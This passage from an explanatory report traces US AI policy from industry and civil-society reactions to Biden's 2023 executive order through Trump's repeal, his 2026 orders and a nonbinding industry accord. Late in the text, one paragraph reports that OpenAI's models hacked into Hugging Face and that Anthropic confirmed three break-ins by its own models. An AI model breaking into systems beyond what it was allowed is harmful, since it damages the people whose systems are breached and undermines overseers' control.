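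The administration did pursue the forecast's goals by other means. Sanger and Kang noted that the administration had recently restricted chip exports to China, and CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* describes a separate order from August 2023 that limited American investment in Chinese AI with military or intelligence uses. Export limits on language models were still under discussion; the *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) quotes Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, as saying in December 2023 that a team was working on the question. The July reporters may have combined several plans into one, but they were right that an executive order could provoke more opposition from industry than the voluntary commitments had.

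### Large companies, trade groups and open-source developers

The largest AI companies reacted calmly. Kent Walker of Google was confident that the company's "longstanding AI responsibility practices" would align with the order's principles, and Smith called it "another critical step forward," according to Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*. Several executives told Roose they were relieved that they would not need a license to train large models. The order didn't take any product off the market, and it made hiring from abroad easier for the companies.

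Some of their trade associations were much more hostile. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, NetChoice general counsel Carl Szabo called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" that would stifle new companies and let bureaucrats shut down investments. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) noted that NetChoice members Google, Meta and Amazon also belonged to groups that welcomed the order. A company that belongs to several associations can praise a policy in public while one of them attacks it.

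Szabo's warning about shutdowns has little support in the order's text, which creates no general power to stop an AI project. He also complained that Biden had not examined how existing rules could apply to AI, but the order encourages regulators to clarify this. His "back door" charge is more serious. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argued that agencies could gradually turn voluntary guidelines into binding rules. For critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, the order openly called for this. Homeland Security would first build NIST's voluntary framework into its safety guidelines, then within 240 days agencies would take steps to make all or parts of those guidelines mandatory.

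In FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order*, Tom Quaadman of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for outside comment. The concern was fair, since much of the work was due within 180 or 270 days, although the order called for public consultation on some questions. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association thought the requirements on companies were poorly matched to the risks. Training compute is indeed a crude measure of danger, but the order required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. Lekas also opposed a "directive" to the FTC on competition, though the order only encouraged the agency to act.

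Start-ups and open-source developers feared that the rules would favor the biggest companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter of concern, signed by Amjad Masad of Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, among others. In a Washington Post story reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2023), Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Casado and Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, also thought the order could affect the open-source community. In Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, called parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture."

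As written, the reporting rule did nearly the opposite of what Horowitz feared, because its general threshold was so high that it would burden only the few companies able to afford such training. Most start-ups would have nothing to report. The order didn't restrict open models either. It cited the substantial benefits and the security risks that releasing weights could bring, and gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy. That could have led to restrictions, but NTIA, the Commerce agency that ran the consultation, concluded in its report that there was too little evidence to justify them.

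Casado made the broader case for open models in his *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) to a Senate forum that December. He argued that many people can inspect open software and find its flaws, that academics need models they can study without a large budget, and that big companies would exploit a licensing system to sideline start-ups. The inspection argument is weaker for AI than for ordinary software, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code.

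### Safety, civil rights and presidential power

Roose expected worried AI safety advocates to be happy with the new requirements, while harder-line activists might have wanted stricter limits or a ban on open models. He quoted no one from either group. The order could still lead to stricter limits, because it asked Homeland Security to recommend within 180 days how to regulate models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Sanger and Kang that the order was an important first step, partly because executive orders set norms. Ian Swanson, whose company Protect AI sells security for AI systems, complained to FedScoop that the White House had listened too much to the biggest companies and not enough to people who work on AI risk.

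Civil rights and privacy groups had pressed the White House to address harms that were already happening, and many were pleased with the order. Nicole Gill, the director of Accountable Tech, praised its efforts against discrimination in the group's *Statement on President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023), but she credited it with "premarket testing requirements" that the text doesn't clearly contain. In an Associated Press story that PBS ran as *Watch live Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the administration was using "the levers it can control," namely guidance, standards and the government's own use of AI.

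Academics who spoke to Scientific American found gaps in the order, and its text mostly supports their criticisms. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, said the order did nothing specific to protect the privacy of biometric data such as face scans. The word "biometric" appears only in a passage on unequal treatment of people with disabilities. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, wanted stronger enforcement against biased algorithms. The order's measures for private companies are mainly guidance and better coordination of existing law. Jennifer King of Stanford worried about military uses and surveillance, which the order left to a later national security memorandum.

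Policing was perhaps the largest gap in the order. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House official who had helped write principles for AI, told Boak and O'Brien that law enforcement's use of AI was one of the government's hardest problems, citing facial recognition and drones. The order requested a report on police surveillance and predictive policing, with recommended safeguards, but did not ban any police use of AI. Its instruction to prevent discrimination in federal programs explicitly excluded agencies' civil and criminal enforcement powers.

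Other critics thought Biden had gone too far. In its *News round-up*, Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, objected that the order expanded the Defense Production Act "in an unprecedented way" and compared it to a 1983 Romanian law that made citizens ask the police for permission to own a typewriter. The comparison fails in one important respect, because the order required companies to notify the government, not to get its permission. But the legal objection was reasonable, since the order asserts a connection between commercial AI and national defense without explaining why a law best known for directing production should cover routine reports on software. Sanger and Kang expected legal challenges.

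Wolfe (2023), in *Safety First*, a newsletter from the libertarian magazine Reason, collected several more objections. Her colleague Ronald Bailey doubted that slowing American companies could help national defense when foreign rivals faced no such rules. The reporting rule would have added paperwork but did not require anyone to slow down. The investor Paul Graham warned that the government was heading toward regulating private individuals' computing "at an exponential rate," presumably because a fixed threshold covers more people as computing gets cheaper. He was right that the cluster rule named individuals as well as companies. However, reaching its threshold in 2023 took tens of thousands of the best AI chips, and the Commerce Department could raise that threshold. Wolfe herself objected that a new president could cancel the order, which Trump did 15 months later.

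## Agency action, repeal and the 2026 order

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In that time, agencies wrote many of the reports and guidelines the order requested. The rule that would have placed the most direct duties on AI companies was proposed but never finalized.

### What agencies did before the repeal

Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST to help with the testing work the order had assigned to NIST, although the order does not mention an institute. The institute could not require anyone to provide a model and relied on agreements with companies, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

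The institute continued after the order's repeal because it did not depend on the order's text. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety." Commerce was still signing testing agreements in May 2026, when Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The Office of Management and Budget finished its rules for agencies' own use of AI in March 2024. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, by Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues, counts 28 broad purposes for which the rules presumed that AI affects people's rights or safety, including decisions on hiring and pay and the tracking of workers' time. Agencies using AI for these purposes had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, get an independent evaluation, keep a human involved in decisions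 and, where practicable, let people opt out.

Shaw and colleagues, writing for two groups that favor stronger regulation, wanted the budget office to go further. Its rules did not cover organizations that receive federal grants, or the software that federal contractors use to manage workers after hiring them. Shaw and colleagues also found that agencies, with the notable exception of the health department, had generally ignored a 2020 instruction to list their legal powers over AI. That record supports Daniel Ho's doubts about whether agencies would complete the much longer list of tasks in the 2023 order.

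The Trump administration replaced the March 2024 rules in April 2025 but kept more of them than its criticism of Biden would suggest. Agencies still have chief AI officers and must still test and monitor "high-impact" AI, which combines the earlier categories for rights and safety. The purchasing rules changed more. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the budget office told agencies to check whether the language models they buy follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." Trump was now using the government's buying power against what the White House considers "woke" AI, whereas Brad Smith of Microsoft had asked Biden to use it to promote NIST's risk framework.

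In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun using the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. That September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule that would have required developers to notify the government every quarter about training runs above the threshold and then answer its questions on testing and security. Commerce had finished neither this rule nor the one on foreign customers of cloud companies when Biden left office.

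### Did enforcement agencies move first?

In May 2023, McCabe suggested that law enforcement agencies might take the first concrete steps to rein in AI. He was right about the timing, since the FTC's investigation of OpenAI's data collection became public about a week before the companies made their voluntary commitments. But the FTC brought no public case against OpenAI while Biden was in office, so it is unclear whether the investigation restrained the company.

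In January 2024 the FTC began a broader inquiry into partnerships between tech giants and AI start-ups, including Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic. Such partnerships can give a large investor influence over a start-up without buying it. In June 2024 McCabe quoted Lina Khan as saying the agency was trying to spot "potential problems at the inception" rather than years later, when they would be harder to fix.

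The inquiry produced a staff report on January 17, 2025, three days before Biden's term ended. The staff warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and make it costly for a start-up to change cloud providers. The report was a study and contained no accusations of lawbreaking.

The June 2024 agreement that McCabe revealed put the Justice Department in charge of any antitrust investigation of Nvidia, and the FTC in charge of any investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI. The two agencies share responsibility for antitrust law, so they agree on which will handle a company before either investigates it. McCabe wrote that the deal allowed the inquiries to proceed, and called it the strongest sign of how much scrutiny of AI had escalated. The Associated Press story on ABC News went a little further, reporting that the agencies had decided to investigate. McCabe's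 more cautious wording fit what followed, since neither agency had brought an antitrust case over AI against any of the three companies by the end of Biden's term.

The FTC did finish some smaller cases. In September 2024 it announced five actions over deceptive uses of AI, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer," and one against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. These cases applied existing consumer protection law to AI products, much as Khan had said the agency could. They did not affect how the largest developers built or tested their models.

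Part of this record was later reversed. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a review of the FTC's past orders and of investigations begun under Biden, to make sure the investigations did not unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr that December.

### The Times's assessment in July 2024

When Harris became the presumptive Democratic nominee, the Times considered what her record meant for the AI industry. It wrote that AI companies had "enjoyed little U.S. regulation" and a chance to shape the views of the White House and Congress, and that their "relatively smooth runway" could continue if Harris won. giga.law's *Under Harris, AI Companies Might Remain Mostly Free of Regulation* excerpts the story without a byline.

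The first part of that judgment was fair. By July 2024 Congress had passed no general AI law, Commerce had not yet proposed its permanent reporting rule, and the voluntary commitments were not enforceable. The forecast about Harris was never tested, because Trump won the election. His approach in 2025 was more favorable to companies than anything Harris had proposed.

### The repeal

In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the 2023 order, calling it a danger to innovation that imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, in a single document that also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. The document contained no reason specific to AI.

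Trump gave his reasons for the repeal three days later in a separate order (reprinted by CounselStack and CustomsMobile). He described existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and set a new goal of sustaining the country's "global AI dominance." He gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan to reach it, which became the July 2025 Action Plan. The order did not identify any project that the 2023 order had stopped or delayed.

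Revocation ended the unfinished instructions to agencies, including the one to collect reports under the Defense Production Act. The act itself remained in force, so a later president could try the same approach. Revocation did not automatically undo finished work, so the January 23 order required officials to review all agency actions taken under the 2023 order and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

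Several parts of Biden's program had never depended on the 2023 order. NIST's risk framework, which Congress had required, remained in place, as did the companies' voluntary commitments, though their value was uncertain.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

The administration had little federal regulation to remove, so it turned to state laws. California had passed a law on the safety of the most advanced models, and New York was finishing a similar one. The White House wanted Congress to override such laws, a step known as preemption, but Congress refused twice in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a preemption provision from a budget bill, and the annual defense bill passed without another, Axios reported.

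Trump signed an order on December 11 that tried to get part of the way there without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order used three kinds of pressure:

- The attorney general would create a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states.
- The Commerce Department would identify the most "onerous" state laws and set conditions on federal broadband money that could cut off funds to states that had them.
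- White House officials would draft a law for Congress that would replace conflicting state rules with a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

The New York Times' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Neuter State A.I. Laws* (2025) called Trump's order a win for tech companies that had lobbied against regulation. It reported Trump's statement that the order would create a single federal framework overriding the state laws, but wrote only that the order "aims to" neuter them. The Times was right to be careful, because the order created no national rules for AI companies. McCabe's role in this story and in the rest of the newspaper's coverage of Trump's AI orders in 2025 and 2026 is unconfirmed.

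The order also divided Trump's supporters. Some Republican governors saw it as a gift to AI companies at the expense of states' rights. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, had misled the president about preemption after failing twice to get it through Congress.

By the middle of 2026, the order had done little to slow state AI legislation. The Commerce Department missed its deadlines for evaluating state laws and setting the broadband conditions, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data policy, told Fortune (2026) that state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, including some by Republicans. An Illinois bill then awaiting the governor's signature would require large developers to write plans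 for preventing catastrophes, as the California and New York laws already do.

The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Members of Congress from both parties had also just released a draft bill that would temporarily preempt some state laws.

### The order of June 2, 2026

The administration became more interested in testing AI after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model apparently able to find security flaws in the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives about the danger. By early May, according to Axios, the Times had learned that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block their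 release.

O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported that Trump canceled a signing ceremony with industry executives on May 21 because the text might weaken the U.S. lead over China. He signed an order on June 2 without a ceremony. Earlier drafts had given the government access to models for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The signed order allows 30 days.

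Much of the order concerns defending government computers, with tasks due within 30 days. Under its section on advanced models, officials first develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, uses the tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model." If it is, the developer may then give the government access to it and help choose the "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get it early.

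The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) counts the 30 days back from a model's release to the trusted partners, which could come well before its public release. O'Brien instead described the 30 days as a period before public release. The order also sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a company could offer much less time and still comply.

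The administration presented this as a break with Biden. Its fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with working "hand-in-hand" with industry. The two orders do differ, though not always in the direction that the fact sheet implies:

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
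|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Commerce must require reports, and developers must then file them | The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency must set up a process that developers may join |
| What is reviewed | Developers' plans, security measures and test results, covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | The model itself, chosen for its cyber abilities |
| Which models | At first, any above a published computing threshold | Those that the NSA director designates, using classified tests |
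| When | From the planning of training onward | For up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Whether it binds companies | Yes, but only to report | No |

Trump's order, unlike Biden's, lets the government examine a model directly before others get it, but only if the company agrees. The government would learn more from this than from a company's account of its own tests. The order also rules out using its section on advanced models to create mandatory licensing or approval before release. Neither president claimed a general power to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public.

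The 2026 order is much narrower as well. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that it focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the order's definition. The order also gives no role to CAISI, the government's existing center for testing AI, and a Commerce spokesperson declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why.

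Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a step in the right direction but thought it gave the NSA director too much discretion. He feared the government could use the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Designation by itself imposes no duty on a company, which limits the danger. His worry about the choice of trusted partners is more plausible, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order gives no criteria for choosing who gets it.

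Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also supported the policy but told O'Brien that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled." This is only partly true, because the June order did not restore the duty to report that Trump had dropped, and the government's voluntary testing agreements had continued under a new name.

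### A private framework and a public accord

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Axios that they had met the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but they would not publish the result. People briefed on the text told Axios that the framework covered only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and only if they had "state-of-the-art" capabilities and posed national security risks (*Scoop*, August 4, 2026). It defined neither condition clearly. The June order had not excluded open models, so the framework narrowed the policy's scope further.

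The framework had detailed rules for protecting a model during the review, including secure storage, limits on employees' access and logs of who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem and misses any danger that arises while the company uses an early version internally.

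In July, OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three break-ins by its own models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that keeping the White House framework for testing AI models private was "baffling." Sources told Axios for a second *Scoop* (2026) on September 9 that the final text had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release. Companies had seen the text at a meeting where they could not photograph or scan it, and were largely working from memory. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

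On September 29 the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence," and a public agreement with industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the agreement, a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. The headline of Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, indicates that the agreement is morally rather than legally binding.

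The accord resembles Biden's voluntary commitments of July 2023, which all of its signatories except xAI had also signed. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord. In principle, the independent audits would fill a gap in the earlier commitments.

On December 3, 2026, company leaders and the heads of Trump's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which the 2023 commitments had also lacked, for the accord's four main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors. The accord remains nonbinding.
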